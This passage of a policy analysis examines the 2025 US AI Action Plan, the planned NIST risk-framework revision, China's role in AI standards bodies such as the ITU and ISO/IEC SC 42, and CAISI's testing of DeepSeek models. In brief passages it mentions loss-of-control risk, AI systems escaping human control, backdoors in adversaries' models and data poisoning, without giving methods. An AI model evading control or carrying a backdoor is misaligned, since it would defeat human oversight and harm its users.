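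Both governments gave less attention to bias and more to security, and both presented this as compatible with economic growth. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department would continue to deal with bias and discrimination. But Lutnick did not name another programme or body to take on that work in his statement. Kyle also wrote that the UK must not ignore risks from "the models themselves", as distinct from the people who misuse them. This refers to the problem of loss of control, which the American list no longer included.

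The British announcement does not mention dominating standards or resisting other countries' regulation. Kyle told his institute to test models "wherever they come from", because a model's origin did not change whether it was a security risk. Lutnick's list covers American systems too, but it reserves the search for backdoors and malign influence for adversaries' systems. The Trump administration chose both to move from "safety" to "security" and to give its testers a part in international competition. Britain's example shows that a government could make the first change without the second.

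## What the AI Action Plan of July 2025 says about standards and China

In June 2025 Lutnick told CAISI to help secure American dominance in international AI standards, but he did not explain how. On July 23 the administration published the action plan that Executive Order 14179 had called for. The plan assigned the work in international bodies to the State and Commerce departments.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, who was both Secretary of State and national security adviser. NIST (2026) counts more than 90 recommended actions, over 25 of which name NIST. The actions are recommendations to federal agencies, so they create no legal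 powers and provide no funding.

### The passage on Chinese influence

The passage headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" consists of one paragraph and one recommended action. The paragraph names six bodies or forums that have proposed rules or strategies for AI: the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU, and ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names. Only the ITU writes technical standards as a main activity. The paragraph does not mention ISO or IEC, the parent organisations of SC 42. China is not a member of the G7 or the OECD, so any influence it has there must be indirect.

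The White House argued that too much of the work of such bodies has called for burdensome regulations, produced vague "codes of conduct" promoting "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", or been influenced by Chinese companies "attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance".

Only the complaint about facial recognition concerns China. The other two would apply even if China took no part in these bodies. The G7, for example, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 with American support and without Chinese participation. The heading therefore covers a broader disagreement over international AI governance, much of it with friendly governments.

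The White House also gave no evidence for the charge against Chinese companies. None of the plan's 30 footnotes is in the part on international policy. Chinese companies did propose facial recognition standards in the ITU, but the White House did not specify in the plan which proposals it meant or whether any succeeded.

Under the recommended action, the State and Commerce departments would use the US position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The action has no deadline, budget or measure of success. Few of the plan's other actions have deadlines either, though the White House did ask CAISI to convene meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year.

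The three criteria can also conflict. Suppose a Chinese company proposes a sound method for measuring the error rate of image-recognition software. American companies might benefit from the standard, which would satisfy the first criterion, but supporting it would add to China's record of successful proposals. The plan gives an American delegate no way to decide whether to support it. The decision was easier under the 2023 strategy, which opposed standards that China promoted without regard to their technical merit. This implies that a good Chinese proposal deserves support.

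The departments can carry out the action directly in the ITU, but in SC 42 they depend on ANSI and American companies. The White House did not mention ANSI in the plan or offer help with the cost of sending engineers to meetings, although greater participation had been the main remedy in the 2023 strategy.

NIST interpreted the action mildly in March 2026 slides for an advisory committee, which matched the plan's recommendations with NIST projects. The slides paired this action with NIST's "zero drafts", preliminary texts that NIST prepares with outside contributors and then hands to a private standards process. They quoted the action only as far as "promote innovation", omitting its references to American values and authoritarian influence. On this reading, NIST could comply by helping committees start sooner with a better draft. NIST's tone had hardened by September 30, 2026, when it updated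 a programme page that now lists combating adversaries' "growing influence" among its aims for standards.

### Four meanings of "standards"

The plan is hard to judge as standards policy partly because the White House used the word "standards" for at least four different things. Different people decide each of them, so success with one may not help the others.

| Meaning | Use in the plan | Who decides |
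|---|---|---|
| Formal technical documents | Advocacy in "standard-setting bodies"; the complaint about facial recognition | Members of bodies such as ISO, IEC and the ITU |
| De facto standards | The claim about the largest AI ecosystem; open models that "could become global standards" | Customers and software developers |
| Security requirements for exports | Deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards" | The US government |
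| National standards for particular sectors | AI in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture | Companies, agencies and researchers convened by NIST |

An American company that sells software for reading X-rays could encounter all four. It might hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the formal standard for managing AI. Its file format might become a de facto standard because most hospitals use it. The Commerce Department might require certain protections on its servers before supporting a sale abroad. A group convened by NIST might agree on how American hospitals should measure the software's error rate.

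The sector standards are closest to earlier American policy. The White House blamed slow adoption of AI in fields such as healthcare partly on distrust and on "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". Biden's officials had also argued that people use a technology more readily when they have reason to trust it. The White House asked NIST to bring industry, government and universities together to write national standards faster and to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks.

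The export standards are the least clear. The White House wanted to offer friendly countries "full-stack" packages of American hardware, models, software, applications and standards, through a programme that the Commerce Department later set up. The White House did not specify which standards would go into a package or who would approve them. The choice of standards could matter under WTO rules if a buyer's government wrote an American security specification into its own regulations in place of a relevant international standard.

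Some of the plan's standards are government specifications, which officials can impose on their own agencies and contractors without the agreement of foreign delegates. Defence and intelligence agencies were to work with NIST on technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and the intelligence agencies were to publish their own standard on AI assurance, meaning the checks that show a system works as intended.

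### Whether the largest ecosystem sets the standards

The introduction to the plan contains its boldest claim about standards: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The White House stated this as a fact and did not argue for it. The rest of the plan suggests an argument with five premises:

1. The United States has the largest AI ecosystem, or can build it.
2. Other countries will build their own AI services on the largest ecosystem available to them.
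3. Once they have done so, leaving will be expensive.
4. The formats and practices of that ecosystem will therefore become the standards that everyone follows.
5. The country where the leading companies are based will control those standards.

The White House supported the first premise by pointing to American leadership in data centre construction, computing hardware and models. It never defined "largest", which could refer to revenue, computing power, number of users or number of downloads, and one country might not lead on all of them. The definition matters because Chinese developers can also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The White House wrote in the plan that such models could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

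The White House warned that foreign buyers would turn to America's rivals if the United States did not meet their demand. That is a good reason to sell them American technology, but it assumes that they have alternatives, and a country with alternatives may buy from both sides. The plan would also tighten the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. If those controls work, a large part of the world will have to build on other technology, which would make a single global standard less likely.

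The difficulty of switching suppliers varies widely. A bank that sends questions to a chatbot and receives text back can switch with modest effort, but a laboratory that has spent ten years writing software for one type of chip may have to rewrite much of it.

This did happen with Nvidia's CUDA, a set of programming tools first released in 2007 for running general calculations on the company's graphics chips. In 2008 an industry consortium called the Khronos Group published OpenCL, an open specification for doing similar work on chips from several manufacturers. Researchers still built much of the early deep learning software on CUDA. Each new library gave other programmers another reason to choose Nvidia, and CUDA became a de facto standard.

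The case supports the White House's first four premises but gives weaker support for the last. Nvidia, not the US government, controls CUDA. AMD, another American chipmaker, faced the same obstacle as foreign competitors. A government can restrict exports of Nvidia's chips, but it cannot use CUDA to write the rules for testing a medical AI system or auditing a bank.

In mobile telephony, by contrast, a committee wrote the standard first and the largest ecosystem grew up around it. European telephone authorities began designing a common digital system, GSM, in 1982, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute later took over the work. At the start of the 1990s the United States had more mobile subscribers than any other country, but its regulators let operators choose among competing digital systems. European operators had committed to GSM, and manufacturers could sell the same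 equipment in many countries. By the mid-2000s about four-fifths of the world's mobile connections used GSM.

GSM is an imperfect comparison, since most AI systems don't need a shared interface. But the two cases suggest where the White House's claim is likely to hold. Market share can decide which format or programming tool prevails when each new user makes it more useful to the others. It has much less influence over standards enforced through law, procurement or audits. Even if a US company had the best-selling model, the United States would still have one vote in SC 42, and the company would still have to meet ISO/IEC 42001 if a customer required certification.

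The claim may become more important as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, need common ways to identify themselves and exchange data. No consensus standards for agents existed when *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) described NIST's plans for them. If one company's protocol spreads before a committee agrees on another, it could become the de facto standard, as CUDA did.

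### The order to revise NIST's risk framework

The plan's most specific instruction about an existing document is for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in January 2023, after Congress asked for it in a 2020 law. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, and it has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank using AI to assess loan applications, for example, would make someone responsible for the system (govern), work out whom its mistakes could hurt (map), test how often it makes them (measure), and decide whether to fix, restrict or withdraw it (manage).

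No outside standards body has approved the framework, but it is influential as a common reference. In comments to the White House before the plan, IBM argued that American AI diplomacy should keep using it to align allies' policies with those of the United States. PepsiCo credited it with encouraging allies and partners to adopt governance models that match American principles. Schlenoff quoted both companies in a presentation promoting NIST's work, so their views are not a representative sample. Still, they show why companies with no special interest in AI safety wanted to preserve the framework.

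The White House placed its order in a section on free speech. The order is easiest to defend on misinformation, because someone has to decide which statements are false, and official guidance that treats misinformation as a risk could encourage companies to suppress lawful opinions. The case is weaker for climate change, since measuring how much electricity a data centre uses restricts nobody's speech. The framework is also voluntary for companies.

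How much NIST would have to change depends on how it reads the order. The framework's executive summary contains none of the three terms, though a later category refers to diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce. A narrow edit would affect a few passages, but a broad one could remove related ideas, such as unequal outcomes and environmental harm, and weaken one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, "fair with their harmful biases managed". The bank would then have less official guidance on checking whether its system wrongly rejects more applicants from one racial group than another.

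The White House's footnote cites only the 2023 framework, not the companion profile on generative AI that NIST published in July 2024. The profile lists information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impact among its risks. An agency following the instruction literally could revise the framework and leave the profile unchanged, even though the profile contains more of the material to be removed.

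A broad revision could also weaken American influence in standards bodies. NIST took the framework's definitions of social responsibility and sustainability from ISO and ISO/IEC documents and promised to keep the framework aligned with international standards. If NIST deletes ideas that those documents retain, foreign companies will find it harder to use the framework alongside the international standards.

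More than 16 months after the order, NIST appears not to have published a revised framework. In March 2026 it listed the revision under "Looking Ahead". In June, its *AI Risk Management Framework* page said that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August another NIST page described the new version as in progress. NIST's programme page, updated on September 30, announced no replacement. In November, *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026), written outside NIST, was still comparing version 1.0 with a separate set of AI controls.

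Deleting a few references would not take 16 months, so NIST may be attempting a larger rewrite, or it may not consider the task urgent. Meanwhile, NIST has kept building on the existing version. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would advise operators of services such as power and water on managing AI risks.

### Safety work under other names

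The White House recommended a good deal of safety work in the plan, but the word "safety" appears in the main text only in the term "safety-critical".

| Safety problem | The plan's term | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | National security risks | CAISI tests advanced models with their developers |
| Models whose behaviour nobody can explain or predict | Interpretability, control and robustness | A research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) |
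| Systems that fail in use | Incident response | NIST helps develop standards and methods for response teams |
| People using AI to make dangerous pathogens | Biosecurity | Federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers |
| Fake audio and video in court | Synthetic media | NIST considers a guideline and benchmark for detecting deepfakes |

The biosecurity recommendation is the strictest. The White House asked for a way to enforce it "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and proposed nothing as firm for AI developers.

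The research programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness comes closest to the traditional concerns of AI safety researchers. Interpretability is the study of why a model produces a particular output. Control means limiting the harm a model can do even if it behaves badly. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand inputs designed to make a system fail, such as a sticker that causes a car's camera to misread a road sign. The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain a model's output, which it said makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The programme could therefore appeal both to researchers worried about losing control of AI and to generals who want dependable equipment.

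The White House did not define "control", however, or mention the possibility that an AI system could escape human control. Its list of risks for CAISI to test covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and new security vulnerabilities. Lutnick's June list did not include nuclear risk, and neither list includes autonomy, which Biden's 2024 memorandum required the AI Safety Institute to test.

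The plan names CAISI in 17 of its recommended actions, one of which appears twice, word for word. The center leads or hosts only a few of them, including testing American models for national security risks, examining adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. In most of the others it supports a larger agency, for example by helping the Department of Homeland Security set up a center for sharing information about threats to AI systems.

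None of the 17 actions mentions international standards bodies. CAISI could still help, because it is part of the Commerce Department, but the White House did not repeat Lutnick's instruction about dominance. The White House gave CAISI much more work on evaluation and security and recommended recruiting leading AI researchers, without proposing a budget to pay them.

The White House justified testing American models partly by pointing to foreign competition. It argued that because the United States leads in AI, dangers in American models probably indicate what adversaries will soon have. This argument gives an administration opposed to regulation a reason to look for dangers in American companies' products, but less reason to protect people from dangers that no adversary could exploit.

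At least some of the work under these new names has covered ordinary safety problems. The plan prompted a NIST workshop in May 2026 that drew more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that they discussed cyberattacks on AI as well as harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that the administration has used for all AI since September 2026.)

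### First reactions

Early coverage presented the plan as more than deregulation. *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, covered the plan's recommendations for evaluating AI and developing standards as well as its attack on bureaucracy and the changes to NIST's framework.

American companies had argued for much of this before the plan was published. The wireless industry's trade association, CTIA, said that private-sector standards development would strengthen American technological leadership. Salesforce wanted guidelines and frameworks from a body such as NIST because businesses and consumers still did not trust AI. Microsoft urged the government to strengthen and invest in NIST so the United States could keep its place in international technical discussions. Schlenoff included these comments in the same NIST presentation.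 The White House largely adopted the argument about trust and gave NIST a central role, but it did not promise the investment Microsoft had requested, even though an agency needs experts who can attend meetings in order to influence them.

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, published a more critical response, *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, after China released its own action plan on July 26. The response welcomed the American plan's aim of countering China in international governance bodies but objected to its tone toward partners, which the plan presents largely as possible customers or as obstacles "to be brought into compliance". It also criticised the use of export packages to make other countries dependent on American technology.

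The text mostly supports this. The White House wrote of a "global alliance" and of like-minded nations working together, but it also proposed secondary tariffs and other penalties for countries that supply what the United States withholds through export controls, and it wanted to "induce" allies to adopt matching controls.

This complicates standards work, because the United States cannot pass or block a draft in SC 42 without allies. Japan and the Netherlands are among the countries most exposed to the threat of penalties, because both make equipment that China needs to produce advanced chips. They are also among the countries whose support American delegates would normally seek.

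## How much influence China has in AI standards bodies

The allies whose votes Washington needs may ask whether its complaint about China is true. The White House gave one example in the action plan, that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. They did try this at the ITU, where their best-known draft failed but many less noticed ones passed.

### The facial recognition proposals at the ITU

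The case became widely known in December 2019, when the Financial Times reported on leaked ITU documents. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* names three of the companies involved: the equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom.

The facial recognition draft came from China Telecom. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) dates the proposal to 2019, but the ITU's public work programme entry, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), shows that the project began in November 2017, two years before the leak.

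China Telecom's draft required surveillance systems to find faces in pictures and video, record features including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, and store them in a searchable database. The systems also had to be able to compare one image with another, one image with a library, and one whole library with another. The draft suggested that police could compare two libraries to check a national list of fugitives against the entire local population. It also suggested using the systems to confirm employees' attendance at work and to track people who often appeared in the same part of a shopping mall.

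European critics objected that recording race could lead to discrimination, and that the draft did not clearly stop operators from selling the data. They also argued that legislators, not engineers, should decide when police may use facial recognition. Several governments also objected to the procedure. The draft was on the ITU's faster approval route until March 2020, when the ITU moved it to the stricter route for texts with policy implications. The ITU stopped work on it in April 2021.

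By then, other ITU texts already covered some of the same functions. *Geopolitics of digital standards* counted 33 projects with "surveillance" in their titles on the ITU's agenda between 2017 and 2020, led by editors from Chinese companies and institutions. By November 2021, the ITU had approved 15, dropped two and was still studying 16.

One approved ITU text, *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019), describes how a user could submit a picture of a person and search large amounts of video for a similar face, body or clothing. Another, *Requirements and service description for video surveillance* (2019), lists face identification as an optional feature. The ITU's programme for 2025 to 2028 includes a draft on vehicle recognition in surveillance video.

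The White House was therefore right that Chinese companies tried to influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and on surveillance in general they succeeded. But others have written such standards too. ISO and IEC published a standard on biometrics in video surveillance in 2019 that refers directly to facial recognition, and one of their joint committees has produced more than 100 biometric standards. Some critics of China Telecom's draft had wanted ISO and IEC to handle the subject.

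The count of 33 omits the clearest case of a company turning its own design into an international standard, a smart street light standard that the ITU approved in June 2019. The ITU's *Requirements and functional architecture of smart street light service* (2019) shows that the standard's editors came from China Mobile and ZTE. Its supporters included China's industry ministry and Egypt. The stated purpose is to save energy and simplify maintenance, but Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) reports that the text mirrors the design of a ZTE product and includes an option to put video monitoring on lampposts.

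### Who uses the ITU's surveillance standards

The effect of these texts depends on whether anyone follows them. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* quotes Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, as saying that African states tend to go along with the ITU because they lack the resources to write standards themselves. This is plausible, since a small interior ministry buying cameras could copy an ITU text into its tender. A company whose products already match the text would then have an advantage.

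But the press accounts name no law or tender that did so. Biometric Update mentions that Uganda bought Huawei cameras with facial recognition, but the purchase doesn't show that Uganda followed a standard. The South China Morning Post cites a September 2019 report that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology in 63 countries. The ITU had approved its text on searching surveillance video only four months earlier, so that text can hardly explain the sales.

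ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours industry-led standards, argued in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) that governments and companies can ignore a bad ITU standard. It cited a 2012 standard on deep packet inspection, a technique for examining the contents of internet traffic. It was unclear who used that standard, if anyone. ITIF may underrate how easily a voluntary standard becomes compulsory through procurement, but the burden of proof is on those who say these standards have changed what governments buy.

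### What the Chinese figures count

The most recent figures come from China's market regulator, which oversees the national standards body. It announced on November 24, 2026, that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 are foundational, covering subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing.

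A week later, *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* ("Are China-led AI standards being used overseas?", People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026) gave more figures. One of them is also 78, but this is the number of Chinese national standards that the regulator is translating into 12 languages, after a first batch of 15 that included versions in Khmer and Lao. Translating these standards does not make them international standards.

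| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 78 international standards | Projects that China led in many different committees | How many are finished, and how many other countries led |
| 78 translated standards | Chinese national standards in a translation programme | Whether anyone abroad will adopt them |
| Nearly 400 experts | Chinese experts registered for AI work across ISO and IEC | How many attend meetings or write text |
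| 155 registrations | Chinese registrations in SC 42 | How many different people they represent |
| 2 of 5 working group leaders | Chinese leaders of SC 42's standing groups | How far they affect the content |

The 78 international standards cover much more than most people would call AI. The examples in People's Daily Overseas Edition include smart water management, equipment maintenance in factories and a guide to smart warehouses. ISO members had approved the warehouse guide only as a project, so the total seems to include unfinished work.

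SC 42 gives a better measure because it is the main international committee on AI. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), written by an observer whom European standards bodies keep in China, lists six published SC 42 documents led by Chinese experts and five more still in progress in December 2025. SC 42 had reported 40 published documents and 61 projects that September, so Chinese experts led about 15 percent of the published documents and 8 percent of those in progress.

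Only two of the six published documents are full international standards. Two others are technical specifications, which carry less authority, and two are technical reports, which provide information without setting requirements. Simply counting documents gives an overview of computing methods the same weight as a standard that customers might write into contracts.

The figures for experts are also hard to interpret. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) put the number of Chinese experts in SC 42 at 106 in July 2025. The 155 in People's Daily Overseas Edition is a count of registrations, so someone who belongs to three working groups may appear three times. The number of people may therefore have grown much less than the apparent increase of almost half in 17 months.

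### How China compares with the United States and Europe

Chinese experts lead SC 42's working groups on data and on computational methods. The committee's business plan listed only one Chinese leader in September 2025, so China seems to have gained a post that autumn. But ISO still lists an American chair and secretariat, the committee's most senior positions.

China's presence in ISO and IEC as a whole has grown quickly. Carnegie Endowment (2023) reports that China took part in 668 ISO committees in 2021, up from 465 in 2005, and ranked third behind the United Kingdom and Germany. It ran 69 ISO secretariats that year. Its position in IEC was weaker. In November 2021 it ran 11 secretariats there, compared with 36 for Germany and 27 for the United States, according to SESEC's *Participation in ISO*.

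The most careful comparison is the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), an Australian study of more than two decades of records. It found that China had become the most active participant in the two organisations combined and had increased its leadership posts by a factor of 5 to 17, while American engagement had levelled off or declined.

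The study compared how many of these posts each country held with measures of its innovation. China's rise mostly matched the growth of its economy and research, while European countries held more posts than their output would predict. The study found no apparent capture or distortion of ISO and IEC so far, but said it could emerge later.

Whether China or the United States appears more influential also depends on which organisations one counts. In October 2021, Chinese organisations held 20 senior posts in 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards, and American ones held 12. In the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols, the United States had 56 percent of working group chairs and China had 3 percent. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) looked at 39 organisations and found that the United States held at least half the votes in 11 of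 them. None of these figures is specific to AI.

### How participation data misled Washington

The Biden White House used data that NIST had collected in 2019 to support its 2023 standards strategy. ITIF's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* argues that national security officials misused the data by treating a growing number of Chinese submissions as growing Chinese influence.

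According to ITIF, NIST had gathered the data for Trump's first National Security Council to show nearly the opposite, that participation in standards work was broad and diverse. The sample covered relatively few organisations. When NIST separately asked for evidence on China's conduct, the responses showed no systematic malign influence.

The number of submissions is a particularly poor measure of influence because Chinese agencies have paid companies for making them, whatever their quality. A company that submits 50 weak proposals has less influence on a standard than one whose single draft the committee adopts almost unchanged. ITIF wrote that Chinese participants had sent dozens or hundreds of poor proposals to the ITU, most of which probably did little besides waste reviewers' time.

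The number of projects a country leads is a better measure of its influence than the number of submissions it makes, because other countries must at least approve a project before it starts, and the leader gains an advantage by writing the first draft. But experts from other countries can rewrite that draft, and their national bodies can vote it down, so the only way to tell whether a country used its advantage is to look at the standard.

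Both governments have reasons to quote the larger numbers. The Chinese regulator can use them to show that its programme is working, and American officials can use them to argue that China is a threat.

### A China-led standard on data quality

ISO/IEC 5259-4, published in 2024, describes how an organisation should manage the quality of the data it uses to train and evaluate machine learning systems. It is a good test of China's influence because Chinese officials present it as a success.

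ISO/IEC 5259-4 applies to organisations of any type or size and follows data from acquisition through preparation, labelling and evaluation to use. Labelling means attaching the right answer to each example, such as marking which X-rays show a tumour. A company building a tumour detector could use the standard to set up a process for assigning and checking this work, so that the model is not trained on one doctor's mistakes.

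The standard deals with how well an organisation manages its data, and it is hard to find a Chinese state interest in that scope. It does not define specific services, platforms or tools, so it does not require a Chinese product. It also makes no political distinctions about content.

China has an industrial interest in a shared method for building better datasets. At the December 2025 meeting that SESEC attended, a Chinese standards official said that the country's general-purpose models relied largely on foreign datasets because good Chinese data was scarce. A shared method would help Chinese developers and their competitors equally.

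Fan Kefeng, vice president of the institute that coordinates much of China's AI standards work, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that EU bodies had adopted the standard ISO/IEC 5259-4 and that it had become an important reference for assessing compliance with European AI rules. The claim about adoption is accurate, since the European standards bodies published the standard as EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 in May 2025.

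*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a standard from SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the EU cites it in its Official Journal. It is therefore at best an exaggeration to say that following ISO/IEC 5259-4 by itself proves compliance.

### The guidance on generative AI risks

A more sensitive project is ISO/IEC TS 25568, guidance on addressing risks in generative AI. China leads the project, and experts from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud contribute to it. Xinhua reports that the guidance responds to deepfakes and to model "poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts a model, for example by tampering with its training data. In November 2026 the Chinese regulator still called it a standards proposal.

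Political interests could influence this guidance more easily than a text on data quality, because someone has to decide which outputs are harmful. People's Daily Overseas Edition quotes a Chinese standards expert who expects companies to use the guidance for content moderation, among other things. In China, content moderation includes political censorship. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a Chinese government think tank's safety benchmark that tests how models handle territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. An international standard that treated criticism of China's territorial claims as a safety risk would serve the Chinese state.

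The best evidence about ISO/IEC 25568 suggests the opposite. In December 2025 a Chinese committee discussed a national standard on the same subject. Most of its drafters were also working on the international standard, and they had borrowed its framework. But an expert from Alibaba Cloud told the meeting that the international standard's technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. The changes needed would be so large that China could not publish the result even as a modified version of the ISO/IEC document.

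Chinese experts probably had to draft 25568 in a form other countries would accept. If they could have written China's domestic requirements into it, they would have had little need to rewrite it so heavily for use at home. Even without controlling the content, China may gain prestige from leading the project, and Chinese companies may find it easier to show foreign customers a familiar document.

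International standards also influence China's own. China has adopted SC 42's standards on AI terminology and management systems, and its national standard on assessing AI risk management, published in October 2025, draws on an ISO/IEC guide without copying it.

### China's action plan and the proposed cooperation organisation

Premier Li Qiang announced China's 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, three days after the White House published the American plan.

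ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) summarises what the plan says about standards. China called for dialogue among national standards bodies, faster work on security, industry and ethics standards, and use of the ITU, ISO and IEC. It also wanted standards to help eliminate algorithmic bias, an aim NIST had removed from its consortium agreement four months earlier. For developing countries, it proposed help with data centres and networks, along with a "unified computing power standards system".

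The proposal on computing power may have the most commercial significance. Chinese committees are already writing standards to make AI chips from different manufacturers work together, and a standards official said at the December 2025 meeting that China was moving toward an ecosystem with domestic chips, models and tests. Nvidia benefits because moving software off its CUDA tools is expensive. If foreign data centres adopted common interfaces that Chinese chips supported, they could switch to those chips more cheaply. That would serve China's national interest, although AMD and many customers would also welcome common interfaces.

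On the same day, China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. It would aim to coordinate international work on AI, complement the United Nations, share Chinese advances and help prevent a few countries or companies from monopolising the technology. Any authority it had over standards would depend on its charter and on who joined.

In late 2026, China was conducting its standards diplomacy largely through other channels. The regulator's account in People's Daily Overseas Edition describes a working group for Southeast Asia, cooperation through the BRICS group and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and joint projects with Laos and Cambodia, but does not mention the proposed organisation. China and Russia have also set up a group that is studying how to test large models.

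China is translating national standards, including a series on how AI agents from different companies identify and communicate with one another. This series may matter more than another SC 42 guide because agents need shared interfaces. If Laos builds public services on the series, it could become a de facto standard there. So far, the regulator has announced translations and joint projects, but not widespread use.

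European standards bodies have also stayed in contact with China. CEN-CENELEC (2026) reports that Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards, spoke at a standards forum during the Shanghai conference in July 2026. The United States wants its partners to help counter Chinese influence, but some of them are also talking to China about the same standards.

### Whether China wants control

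Many American and European analysts see these activities as a bid for control. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, Graham Brookie argues that China ultimately wants an order centred on state control to replace the existing one, in which companies and civil society take part. His colleague Kenton Thibaut describes how China has spent years assembling coalitions of developing countries that vote with it in UN bodies, and has supported this effort with technology, training and finance.

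The way China organises its standards work gives this view some support. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* explains that the state agency casting China's vote in ISO also approves standards projects at home, and that the industry ministry represents the country in the ITU. That ministry openly supported ZTE and China Mobile's street light standard. The working groups that SESEC observed also aim to turn Chinese standards into international ones and take more leadership roles.

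Critics often cite New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocol that Huawei proposed in 2019. ITIF wrote that New IP would have made governments and equipment vendors gatekeepers of the network. It also wrote that China persuaded Malaysia to front the initiative and used technology projects in Africa to win support. The United States, the EU and others defeated the proposal at the ITU. Chatham House argues that Chinese delegates have since brought back parts of the design in smaller proposals. *Geopolitics of digital standards*, however, argues that Huawei had invited open discussion, had broken no written rule, and probably wanted a head start in the market.

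Wong and Fedasiuk argue that if other countries adopt rules like China's, Chinese developers will find it easier to export their models, while American developers will face higher costs and political dilemmas. But they concede that China's engagement may have been more for show than substantive, and much of their case concerns regulation and diplomacy, where SC 42 has little influence.

One argument that China's participation is ordinary is that it has the world's second-largest economy and a large AI industry, so its companies would want a say in standards under any government. Much of what looks unusual about their conduct is also common elsewhere. China has offered companies subsidies or tax credits for sending experts to standards bodies, and the United States Studies Centre recommends tax credits for American and Australian companies that send experts. Australia's government says it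 wants international standards to reflect "Australia's values, innovations and expertise".

Some alarm has also arisen because Western coverage mistook "China Standards 2035" for a government master plan. *Geopolitics of digital standards* found that it was a research project whose recommendations the Chinese government had neither published nor approved by late 2021. The study describes Chinese standards work as a hybrid of market and state, though one interviewee said the government "is not in the habit of completely giving up control."

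The evidence that China controls AI standards work is strongest at the ITU and weak in SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI. At the ITU, governments make the formal decisions, many Western companies stay away, and Chinese editors have produced a body of surveillance standards with little competition. ITIF, a severe critic of China's conduct there, wrote in 2023 that the human rights concerns seen at the ITU do not arise in ISO, IEC or their joint committees, because their openness lets other experts catch bad proposals early. The evidence supports the White House's decision to name the ITU in its plan better than it would support an accusation that China has captured AI standards generally.

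People who disagree about China's motives still give the United States similar advice. Wong and Fedasiuk want it to take part in international work on AI governance. The United States Studies Centre recommends training and incentives for companies. ITIF wants a tax credit because keeping one engineer in international standards work can cost a company up to $300,000 a year. These proposals all require people who know the organisations, and Thibaut warned in July 2025 that deep staff cuts at the State Department were about to remove many such people.

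## US government tests of Chinese AI models since September 2025

The US government could test Chinese models without winning a vote in any standards body. CAISI acted on Lutnick's June instructions and the action plan by publishing its first evaluation of Chinese models on September 30, 2025. It published five more over the following year.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI began with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention in January 2025. It compared R1, an update called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4 (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Of the seven, only the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss are open-weight.

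CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Thirteen of them measured performance. Some of the 19 were public, while others were built by CAISI with universities and federal agencies and kept private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

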